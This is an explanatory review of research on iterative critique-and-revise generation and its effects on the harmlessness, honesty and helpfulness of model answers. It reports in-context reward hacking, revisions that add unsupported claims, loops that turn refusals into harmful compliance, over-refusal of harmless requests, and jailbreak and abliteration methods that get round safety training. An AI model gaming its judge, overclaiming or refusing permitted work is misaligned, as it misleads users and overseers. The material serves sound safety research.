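# Does iterative revision change the alignment of what language models write?

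## What is draft-and-revise generation, and what could it change?

In draft-and-revise generation, a language model's first answer serves only as a draft. A critic comments on the draft, a model rewrites it using the comments, and the cycle may repeat. In ordinary single-pass generation, the user gets the first answer unchanged. Developers use revision to remove factual errors, harmful content and clumsy prose, and some use the revised answers to train the next model. It isn't obvious that revising should help, because it can also make a good answer worse, and a rewrite that reads better may be no truer than the draft.

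### Writing an answer once

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To answer a question, the software that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. This procedure never changes earlier tokens, so a model that has made a mistake can only write more text after it. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) contrasts this with how human writers move around in a text, inserting and deleting. Diab trained small models to issue cursor commands instead. They learned to delete an accidental repetition about 85% of the time, but they rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible in context.

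A single pass may already contain something like revision, because many current models reason at length before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such "reasoning" systems have become mainstream, and they generate and compare several answers before settling on one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the re-examinations that followed a candidate answer confirmed it, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. An answer of this kind still counts as a single pass, because the model isn't given the finished text to revise.

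### The loop, and Self-Refine

A revision loop does hand it back. The steps are:

1. A model receives the request and writes a draft.
2. A critic reads the request and the draft and writes comments.
3. A reviser, often the same model, reads the request, the draft and the comments, and writes a new version.
4. The new version goes back to the critic, unless a stopping rule applies. The rule may be a fixed number of rounds, or a score or phrase in the comments which means that nothing is left to fix.

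The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout. All that changes is the text in front of the model.

The founding example of draft-and-revise generation is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). Earlier systems had mostly relied on a reviser trained for the purpose. *Self-Refine* used a single model without further training and gave it three prompts: one asking for a draft, one for feedback and one for an improved version. Each prompt contained a few worked examples. The examples of feedback were "actionable" (they proposed a concrete change) and "specific" (they pointed at the words to change). For instance, given a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback was that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same result. The revised program used the formula. When revising, the model received all the drafts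 and feedback so far, so that it would not repeat a mistake. Feedback and revision were repeated for at most four rounds.

Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The average gain over a single pass was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, had these results:

| Task | What the score counts | Single pass | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
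| Replying in a conversation | Preference of a judge | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference of a judge | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference of a judge | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
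| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

These models are long out of date, but their results are still useful because the well-known average combines different kinds of gain. The two figures for conversation add up to 100 because they are shares of a vote, in which the judge preferred the revised reply about three times out of four. That is a different kind of gain from solving more problems. In mathematics, where each answer was right or wrong, revision gained almost nothing, because the feedback was poor. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

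Two other checks support this. Replacing specific feedback with generic advice lowered ChatGPT's score for reversing sentiment from 43.2 to 31.2, and removing feedback lowered it to zero. For making code faster, removing feedback lowered the score by less than 3 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misplaced the error in 33%, while the reviser misapplied good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small, but it suggests that rewriting was easier than giving good feedback.

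### Who criticises, and what the critic knows

Later systems differ in who or what criticises the draft. In self-revision, which researchers usually call intrinsic self-correction, one model drafts, criticises and rewrites without outside information. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some strong models still struggle with this, partly because they verify their own work unreliably. Other systems use a separate critic model, a person, or a tool. Tools are most common in programming, where a computer can run the draft. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a method called Self-Debugging, in which the model combines test results with its own explanation of the code. It also describes a method in which a debugger tracks the value of each variable at set points in the program.

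The identity of the critic probably matters less than what information the critic has. This distinction is central to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, *Feedback Friction* (2025) and many similar papers. *Feedback Friction* tested three grades of feedback. The simplest was a notice that the answer was wrong. In the next, the model criticised its own answer, but with the correct answer (and a full solution, where one existed) in its prompt. In the richest, a stronger model wrote the criticism from the same material. All three count as external feedback, meaning information that the drafting model did not have, even where the model was its own critic. Even the simple notice qualifies, because the fact that an answer is wrong is often most of the information a reviser lacks. Conversely, a second model with no sources to consult and no tests to run may add little beyond another opinion.

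Systems also differ in how they use the revised text. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes loops of this family as self-evaluation followed by an update to either the response or the model itself. When the response is updated, the user reads the revised version, and every question takes extra computation. Updating the model instead means using the revised answers as training data, so that the new model can answer in a single pass. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies this second use as training rather than improvement during use, since users benefit only after a separate round of training. The best-known example of the second use is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model criticises its answers against written principles. Developers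 can also train a separate model solely to edit other models' answers.

### What a revision can improve or damage

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and much of the research on revision still uses that definition. Harmlessness is the degree to which an answer avoids causing harm or helping someone cause it. Askell and colleagues counted offensive and discriminatory language as harmful, as well as help with dangerous acts. They also expected harmlessness to conflict with helpfulness, most plainly when a user asks for something harmful. The two can also conflict over harmless requests, because a cautious model may decline them (over-refusal).

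Honesty is harder to define. Askell and colleagues started with accurate information and included calibration: a system that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Other researchers separate honesty from accuracy. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if its statements match its beliefs and truthful if they match the world. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this distinction by putting a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then asking about the same fact when the model has no reason to mislead. A model that contradicts its own neutral answer has lied, whether or not that answer is true, so neither accuracy nor honesty guarantees the other. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 0.87 and −0.60).

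Overclaiming is more of a concern than outright lying when judging a rewrite, and it is awkward to ask what a model believes about each sentence it revises. A more practical definition of honesty is asserting only what the writer has grounds for, with no more certainty than those grounds allow. Accuracy is whether the claims are true, so a lucky guess presented as settled fact is accurate but not honest.

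Surface features such as fluency, length, layout and tone can also change a judge's verdict by themselves, and a judge can assess them without checking any claims. Judges usually favour longer texts, so Diab repeated a comparison after cutting both models' texts to the same length and showing each pair in both orders. One judge model's preference for the smaller Reviser model fell from 62.5% to 53.9%. Reviser's texts had been the shorter ones before the cut, so length does not always affect verdicts in the expected direction.

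A revision can improve a text on one of these measures and make it worse on another, because the comments address only some qualities. Madaan and colleagues' conference poster for *Self-Refine* includes an example, apparently not intended as a warning. The model has told a user that it likes reading and, when the user asks why, replies that that is just the way it is. The feedback gives this reply full marks for factuality but one out of three for informativeness. The revised reply explains that reading lets the speaker keep learning and explore new ideas, which makes for better conversation. But if the speaker is a language model, it has added a detailed reason for a hobby it does not have, so the revised reply is less honest than the evasive draft.

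Something similar can happen with harmlessness. A reviser told to remove anything dangerous from medical advice may take out the dose the patient needed. Madaan and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem when they asked a model for acronyms. Some rounds of revision improved one aspect and made another worse, so they scored each aspect separately and used the scores to choose among the versions. The choice is only as reliable as the scores. Repeated revision can also raise the judge's score without improving the actual quality of the text, which is called in-context reward hacking.

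### Fix rate and break rate

Whatever the quality in question, the effect of revision comes down to a small sum. Suppose that a share *a* of the drafts is good by some yes-or-no standard. The fix rate *f* is the share of bad drafts that revision makes good, and the break rate *b* is the share of good drafts that it makes bad. Since bad drafts make up 1 − *a* of the total, revision changes the share of good answers by

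(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

If 800 of 1,000 drafts are good, a reviser with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 10% repairs 40 bad drafts and ruins 80 good ones. The share of good answers falls from 80% to 76%, even though the reviser is twice as likely to fix a bad draft as to break a good one, because there are four times as many good drafts to break. For the share to stay the same, *f*/*b* must equal *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 here.

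The ratio of repair rate to break rate that revision needs to break even rises steeply as drafts get better. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, put it at 3 when 75% of drafts are good and at 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a break rate above one in nineteen means a loss even if revision repairs every bad draft. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A revision loop that helped a weak model in 2023 could therefore harm a strong one with the same repair and break rates. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, observed such losses when they had five models reconsider 1,989 yes-or-no decisions in medicine, science and law after a supposed expert disagreed. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but not by enough to avoid losing accuracy.

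The condition can also be turned into a rule for when to revise. According to *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), revision helps when the share of bad material exceeds *b*/(*f* + *b*), which is one third for the rates in the example. The study applied this rule to the separate facts that a complete answer must contain, so the calculation can describe damage within a single answer as well as across many. If both rates stayed the same in every round, which is a strong assumption, repeated revision would lower the share of good answers from 80% to 76% and then to 73.2%, settling eventually at *f*/(*f* + *b*), or two thirds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a convergence formula of this kind.

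Neither rate is a fixed property of a model. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right alone but only 67.4% after seeing Mistral's work, because it corrected 32 answers and broke 114. Mistral improved from 34.6% to 85.2% after seeing Llama's work, correcting 263 answers and breaking 10. The task also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-revision raised scores on all its benchmarks when results were pooled across models, and that the break rate was unusually low on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify. But in a clue-giving game, one model showed little selectivity, replacing its first clue in about 99% of turns.

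New information often helps a model revise by keeping it from damaging text that was already correct. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that models correcting their own transcripts of speech altered 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the error-free transcripts in three collections when they worked from the text alone. When they could also consult the recording, they altered 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few error-free transcripts among the natural recordings and some of the changes were only to spelling. The models with audio also left more of the text alone in general and repaired slightly fewer errors. Extra input can also increase the damage. When Reitich gave a model additional material from another model while it revised 357 working programs, it broke 100 of them, up from 28 without the material.

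Totals before and after revision are not enough to recover the two rates. Reitich took published results in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-revision. The model might have made 8 correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all 9 of its original errors. To know which happened, we would need a record of each answer before and after revision. Reitich's accounting also works for any other yes-or-no rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, provided that the same rule applies to both versions.

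It therefore applies to safety, where fixing an answer means making an unsafe one safe, and breaking one can mean refusing a harmless request. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, assembled 927 translations of French sentences, 48% of them offensive, and asked models to reconsider them. With the best of several prompts, GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. By the formula, the share of good outcomes rises from 52% to about 87%.

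Offensive translations make up less than half of ordinary traffic. If 1 translation in 100 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, which they might not, the loop would block 76 unsafe translations and 218 harmless ones out of every 10,000. That would be a net loss if a needless refusal were as bad as an offensive translation, but few people would think so. The loop would still be worth running for anyone who thinks an offensive translation is at least three times as bad.

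## Does critique and revision make answers less harmful?

Many systems that try to remove harm from an answer have the model rewrite it, usually following the pattern of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. Their previous assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because human raters had rewarded refusals. The new method replaced human ratings of harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution", which the model applied to its own answers.

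### From a principle to a revised answer

The loop starts with a model that was trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. The requests come from red teaming, in which people try to get a model to produce something harmful. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated another 140,335.

In Bai and colleagues' example, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a fixed instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to remove any such content, the model rewrites its answer to advise strongly against the idea, for the same two reasons.

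The software then replaces the draft with the revised answer, and the process can be repeated. Unlike the reviser in *Self-Refine*, the model doesn't receive its earlier drafts and criticisms. Each answer went through four rounds, whether or not it still needed them. For each round, the software randomly chose one of 16 principles, each a pair of instructions like the two above. Many of the principles were nearly identical, while others focused on particular kinds of harm. The prompts also included worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote a criticism when it was supposed to write a revision.

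The model is revising its own answers, but the principles specify which quality to look for, and later experiments suggest that this guidance matters a great deal.

### What the scores measured

Bai and colleagues read through samples and found that the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes improved an answer further, but this was harder to see. They also scored the answers with preference models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how people would rate a new one. A model trained on judgements of harmlessness gave higher average scores with every further revision, while one trained on judgements of helpfulness gave lower scores.

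Crowdworkers compared finished models, but no one compared the drafts with the revisions. They judged the model trained on the revised answers more harmless than the original helpful model, but less harmless than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. This indirectly supports the preference model's scores. Bai and colleagues also warn that these scores become less reliable as they rise. Since the last revisions scored highest, the steady rise in scores is weaker evidence for running four rounds than it appears.

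The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks because every request in this test was an attempt to provoke harm. Someone who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi would find the draft more helpful than the revision if the app it names existed. Bai and colleagues would have had to test revision on harmless requests too to find out whether it makes good answers worse.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether the criticism was necessary by also asking models for a less harmful version straight away. Criticising first gave small models better harmlessness scores. It made no noticeable difference for large models, although the critiqued revisions stay slightly ahead throughout the paper's plot. The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, wrote criticisms that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Its revisions were still generally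 less harmful than its drafts.

A likely explanation is that the fault is already named in the instruction to revise. A capable model told to "remove anything dangerous" can find the dangerous part without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critique partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if the revision is much the same without it, the critique is poor evidence of why the answer changed. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores either. Bai and colleagues valued a longer list mainly because they expected it to produce more varied revisions for training.

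### Articles of law as principles

Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles ad hoc. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) uses articles of the French Penal Code instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts each request into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. The model under test writes a draft, then reads the articles for the matching themes. For confidential information, it reads an article under which anyone who reveals a secret entrusted to them through their job faces a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The model explains whether its draft could lead to a breach of any article, then rewrites the draft. It does this only once because it sees all the relevant articles together.

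Delage and colleagues compared this with the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI, run for four rounds with the original worked examples. Older collections of harmful requests were no use for the test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused them. They drew 1,000 requests from a collection that disguises its intent, and GPT-5 judged the answers:

| Model | Harmful drafts | Still harmful after Constitutional AI (four rounds) | Still harmful after Statutory AI (one round) | Seconds per request, Constitutional / Statutory |
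|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 / 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 / 32 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a second judge, found more harm at every stage but ranked the two methods in the same order. So both loops removed most of the harm from answers that had got past the models' own safety training, at least as judged by other models.

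It is much less clear whether law makes a better constitution, because the two loops differed in several other ways. The statutory instruction to revise explicitly forbids harmful content in fiction, which is often used to disguise harmful requests, and requires a kind and educational tone. The classifier also gives the critic a hint. When Mistral 7B receives the articles on fraud, their selection indicates that a stronger model classified the request as involving fraud. Constitutional AI had no such external feedback. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the theme's name alone would be enough, though early signs suggested that the full articles help weaker models.

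### Small models without their refusals

Prior safety training makes it hard to tell what critique and revision contribute, so Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, first removed the refusals from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, and a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They used abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories, and criticised and rewrote its answers once.

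The two Llama-based models improved most. The DeepSeek-R1 variant produced no harmful revisions in several categories, though each category had only 15 requests. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest it may have done better than ordinary Llama because it reasons before it answers, but the two models also had different training.

The failures took two forms. Gemma's and Qwen's critiques mostly didn't identify the harm, and some suggested improvements to the harmful answer that could have made it more dangerous. Llama's critiques often did identify the harm, but its revisions then added a warning and left the harmful content in place. More accurate critiques would have helped only with the first kind of failure.

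### Self-refinement as a defence

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, used a similar loop against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They added a separate "cost model", trained to detect harm, and revised only the answers it marked as harmful. The critique prompt also supplied the critique's opening words, which presupposed that the answer had a problem. Without those words, models with little safety training tended to approve any answer that did what the user asked.

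One round of critique and revision, tested on 2,623 answers per model, cut the share of harmful answers from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling and from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr. Three other defences that also needed no training left between 48% and 64% of answers harmful. The rates kept falling until about the fourth round, then levelled off. After ten rounds, about 0.4% of Starling's answers and 1.4% of Zephyr's were still harmful. Llama 2, which had been through safety training, was the only model to reach zero.

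The remaining failures mostly arose in the rewriting, even where the criticism was correct. The reviser has to reread the original request, which in this setting is an attack. An order to begin the answer with an enthusiastic "yes" works on the reviser just as it worked on the drafting model, and another round exposes the reviser to it again. By contrast, Madaan and colleagues found that bad feedback caused most of the failures in code and mathematics, where the request isn't an attack.

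These harm rates are probably too low. The same cost model decided which answers to revise and gave the final scores, so any harmful answer it missed left the loop early and counted as a success. It classified 95.6% of answers correctly on its own test set. Kim and colleagues gave it the answers without the requests, because they had found that some attacks made it flag harmless answers, and the answers stopped after 128 tokens. The loop also stopped revising an answer once the model judged it harmless, so the experiment couldn't measure how often revision makes harmless answers harmful. It measured only how often revision fixed flagged answers, which was about 97% of the time for Starling and 93% for Zephyr.

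### When a refusal becomes an answer

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, found that revision made a small model's answers more harmful. They gave Qwen2.5-3B two sets of harmful requests and had it revise its answers for up to 16 rounds, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer as harmful or harmless. The share of harmful answers rose on both sets, and answers changed from harmless to harmful almost twice as often as the reverse.

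The main difference from the earlier experiments is that the instructions said nothing about safety. Yang and colleagues chose such instructions because they considered them closer to practical use. They report that the model typically justifies its refusal first, then refines the answer, and eventually does what the request asked. This makes sense if the model treats "improve your answer" as "make it more useful", because a refusal is then a poor answer. If so, a developer who adds a general-purpose revision loop to a chatbot could undo some of its safety training without writing any instructions about harm. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and newer models may keep refusing more reliably.

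They also tested debate, in which several models answer, read each other's answers and revise. When all the debaters were copies of one model, harm usually rose too, but by less. Of the Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest gave safer answers after debate than in a single pass, mainly because most of its copies started with safe answers. With the 3-billion-parameter model, two attacks succeeded even though every copy had started with a safe answer.

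Mixing models from different families worked better. Groups drawn from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B usually became about as safe as their safest member, and Qwen and Llama together did better than either alone. Llama was the safest on average, but it sometimes gave a harmful answer where another model had refused. It then tended to adopt the refusal. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same requests, so they have fewer good refusals to adopt.

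### The cost in over-refusal

All these tests used requests meant to provoke harm. A loop that replaced every answer with a refusal would have received a perfect score for harmlessness, so the tests could hardly detect over-refusal.

Some of the experiments tried to account for this. Delage and colleagues told their judges not to credit revisions that were purely evasive or gave no meaningful guidance. But in all 12 of their comparisons, the share of answers that earned credit is exactly 100% minus the share still harmful, so usefulness apparently never changed a verdict. Either revision produced no empty refusals or, more likely, the judges assessed only harm. Kim and colleagues used a reward model to rate the helpfulness of safe answers. After revision, Starling's average fell from 4.47 to 4.18, while Zephyr's rose from 5.01 to 5.44. The before and after averages cover different answers,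 because the second includes only answers that had started out harmful. Three human raters also compared Starling's refined answers with Llama 2's, but they agreed with each other too rarely for the result to mean much.

The wording of the instructions also seems to matter. In Chacón Menke and Tan's early trials, the models flagged and changed harmless answers. Listing the kinds of harm and telling the critic to recommend refusal only "if necessary" prevented this.

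The clearest figures come from Liu and colleagues' translation experiment, which included harmless sentences. Its best result came from GPT-4o-mini with one particular prompt. With other prompts, the same model blocked as little as 26.3% of the offensive translations or refused as many as 31.4% of the harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused a harmless sentence, but it blocked at most 36.3% of the offensive ones. With one prompt, Llama 3.2-3B blocked 93.9% of the offensive translations and 85.4% of the harmless ones, so 52.6% of outcomes were good, compared with 52% for doing nothing. When GPT-4o-mini checked the other two models' translations, it blocked 79.5% of the offensive ones but also refused 17.9% of the harmless ones.

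Liu and colleagues also ran a control, which few studies of revision do. The self-reflection prompts contain words like "safe" and "unsafe", and those words might help by themselves, without any second look at the answer. So they gave the models the same prompts about the French sentence alone, before there was a translation to reflect on. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the seven prompts gave these results:

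| Choice offered to the model | Offensive blocked, with reflection | Harmless kept, with reflection | Offensive blocked, control | Harmless kept, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label it "unsafe" or "safe" | 29.3% | 99.9% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Refuse, or repeat the translation | 75.8% | 97.8% | 54.2% | 100.0% |
| Give probabilities for refusing and repeating | 87.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reflection blocks as much as the control while sparing more harmless sentences (97.8% against 82.9%). They compare the second prompt with reflection to the third prompt without it, which is reasonable for someone who wants to block about 75% of the offensive translations and can choose the wording. When both methods use the same wording, the result depends on the prompt. Reflection blocked far more with the second prompt, blocked more but also refused more harmless sentences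 with the third, and did worse with the first. For Gemini, the control blocked more with all seven prompts, and Llama's best overall result also came from the control (69.3% good outcomes, against 55.6%). So for two of the three models, a safety warning before the translation worked better than a review afterwards.

### What the model recognises

In the first two rows of that table, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the same translations are safe or unsafe by answering with a single letter. It picks the letter that marks a translation as unsafe for 29.3% of the offensive translations when that letter stands for "unsafe", and for 75.8% when it stands for an apology. The model's judgment of its own answers therefore depends heavily on how the question is put.

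Other experiments show a similar gap. Bai and colleagues based their method on the finding that large models picked the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers in more than 90% of 221 comparisons, but the criticisms the models wrote themselves were often wrong. After Chacón Menke and Tan removed Qwen2.5's refusals, it still got 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, but it almost always answered no when asked directly whether an action was wrong. When Liu and colleagues had models check their own texts for gender bias, Gemini sometimes defended the biased version, for example by arguing that calling a flight attendant "she" reflects reality.

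Researchers often call a model's ability to make its own answers less harmful moral self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (a different group from the translation study), credit Ganguli and colleagues (2023) with finding that this ability appears in models with about 22 billion parameters or more and depends on the amount of training as well as on size. Ganguli and colleagues gave the models only a very general instruction to make sure their answers were unbiased and didn't rely on stereotypes.

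Liu and colleagues tested such instructions on Mistral 7B, a smaller model with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and gender, all the improvement came in the first round. When asked to write non-toxic text, the model kept improving for several rounds. For 87% of the 300 requests they examined, the model repeated its previous answer, including the toxic phrase, and added something milder at the end. In their example, the model first wrote that a footballer was suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". Its next version kept the insult and added that many people found the remark toxic and that the player had apologised.

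Liu and colleagues conclude that the correction is superficial, because the model follows the instruction without detecting what is wrong with its text. The pattern resembles the warnings that Llama put around harmful content. The example is strange, though, because the insult is the reason for the suspension and a news report can hardly leave it out. The apology seems worse, since nothing in the draft supports it. It makes the text sound more considerate but possibly less true. It may also lower the toxicity score, because the software scores the whole text and the added neutral words could dilute the insult.

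Liu and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for the next layer to work from. For toxicity, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off these numbers, on labelled internet comments. They took the direction in the hidden states that marked a comment as non-toxic and measured how far the model's states were from it in each round. For stereotypes, they used the hidden states of ten biased statements as the reference. Instructions to be moral moved the states the right way, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the best value for toxicity was about 0.98 and the worst 1.03. Even telling the model the correct answer to a question about stereotypes, which raised its score to 100%, left much of the measured bias in place.

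If the correction is so shallow, it is odd that it converges at all. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. Multiple-choice answers again stopped improving after the first round, and toxicity levelled off within about six rounds on average. In the first round, however, the model received the moral instruction together with the original question, so that round was not a revision. The multiple-choice results therefore mostly show that the model does better in a single pass with a moral instruction than in a single pass without one, much as in the control for the translations.

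Their explanation is that each repetition of the instruction makes the model more certain. They write the probability of an answer *y* to the text so far, *x*, as a sum over two "concepts" *c*, moral and immoral:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *c*, *x*) · p(*c* | *x*)

If every new instruction pushes p(moral | *x*) towards 1, one term eventually dominates the sum, the range of likely answers narrows, and the text stops changing. The formula holds in probability theory for any *c*, so measurements are needed to show that the model works this way. Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty did fall from round to round. The change in the probe's reading between two rounds also predicted, with 83% accuracy, whether uncertainty had fallen. When they inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the reading immediately became more toxic, however many moral instructions had come before. The model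 seems to respond to its latest instruction and to keep no lasting correction from the earlier ones. A text that has stopped changing can also still be harmful, since a model can repeat the same insult every round.

Probes are good at showing that hidden states contain information about toxicity or bias and that this information changes with the instructions. In the 2024 study, probe readings predicted with 88% to 98% accuracy whether a second instruction would fix an answer that the first had left biased. This doesn't establish that the model uses the information. In a revision loop, the model is still processing the toxic draft, so a toxicity probe should respond to it even if the model has recognised the problem perfectly, because a model has to represent an insult to recognise it. The small size of the shift also proves little. If the scale is cosine distance, as its range suggests, then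 1 means that the states are unrelated to the probe's direction, and both 0.98 and 1.03 are close to that.

To find out what the hidden states do, researchers have to change them and see whether the answers change. Abliteration does this by suppressing one direction in the hidden states. This removes most refusals, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to refusing. Abliteration can also damage other abilities. Qwen2.5, for example, lost 20 points on a test of everyday morality. The two studies of moral self-correction instead varied the instructions and recorded the hidden states, and the second leaves the causal questions to future work.

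## Do trained editors, or models trained on revisions, do better than a prompt?

The loops described so far prompt a model to criticise and rewrite, so they are limited by the prompt's wording and the model's ability to spot faults. Developers can instead train a separate editing model, train the drafting model to revise its own work, or use revised answers as training data.

### Aligner, a separate editor

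In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained editing models of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to rewrite the answers of other, often much larger, models. Each training example consists of a question, a draft answer and a corrected answer. About 27,000 questions came from public collections, and several open models wrote the drafts. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then corrected the drafts according to principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving unchanged any that already met them. The human annotators supplied about 27% of the corrections, first making an answer safe and then helpful.

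Aligner reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer in one pass, without writing a critique. It doesn't need the drafting model's weights, so one Aligner can edit drafts from many models, including commercial ones whose weights are secret.

Write *x* for the question, *y*₀ for the draft and *y*c for the corrected answer. Training adjusts the editor, μ, to minimise

−E[log μ(*y*c | *y*₀, *x*)]

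which is low when the editor gives the corrections in the training data a high probability. This is ordinary supervised training with the draft added to the input. Ji and colleagues connect it to the performance of the whole system. If π is the drafting model, the probability that the two together produce *y*c is a sum over every draft *y* that π might write:

π′(*y*c | *x*) = Σ μ(*y*c | *y*, *x*) · π(*y* | *x*) ≥ μ(*y*c | *y*₀, *x*) · π(*y*₀ | *x*)

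The inequality holds because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms shows that the system's loss is at most the editor's loss plus a constant, so training the editor lowers this bound. The bound is very loose, though, because *y*₀ is only one of an enormous number of possible drafts. It also guarantees nothing about drafts from a model the editor has never seen, which are the drafts people would normally use the editor on.

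A correction may be easier to learn than an answer because the editor can copy most of the draft. It only has to learn what separates a worse answer from a better one, and a small model may be enough for that. Ji and colleagues first trained their editor on examples in which the draft and the correction were identical, so that it would copy by default, and then on real corrections. This warm-up improved the final results.

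They also looked for a direction in the editor's hidden states that controls how much it rewrites. Adding more of this direction made the editor change more of the draft, and subtracting it made the editor copy. The amount of change rose almost linearly with the amount added (R² of about 0.93). Unlike the probes in the studies of moral self-correction, this is a causal test, so it is good evidence that the direction controls how much the editor changes, but not that the editor changes the right things.

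### What the reported gains count

Ji and colleagues tried the editors on 11 models. GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared the drafts with the corrected answers. The reported gain is the corrected answers' wins minus their losses, as a share of all comparisons, so a gain of 20% can mean that the corrected answers won 60% of comparisons and lost 40%.

The 7-billion-parameter editor's average gain in helpfulness is 68.9% in the paper's abstract but 21.9% in its results section. Both figures come from the same table. The higher one is the average of the gains for empathy in emotional conversations (82.5%) and for a set of dialogues to summarise (55.2%). The lower one is the average gain in helpfulness on two sets of 700 harmful requests, where harmlessness rose by 23.8%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to readers who care about safety.

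Honesty improved least. The average gain was 4.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and GPT-4 scored slightly worse with all three sizes of editor. The test checks whether answers are true, so it measures accuracy more than honesty, and a small editor can add few facts that GPT-4 lacks.

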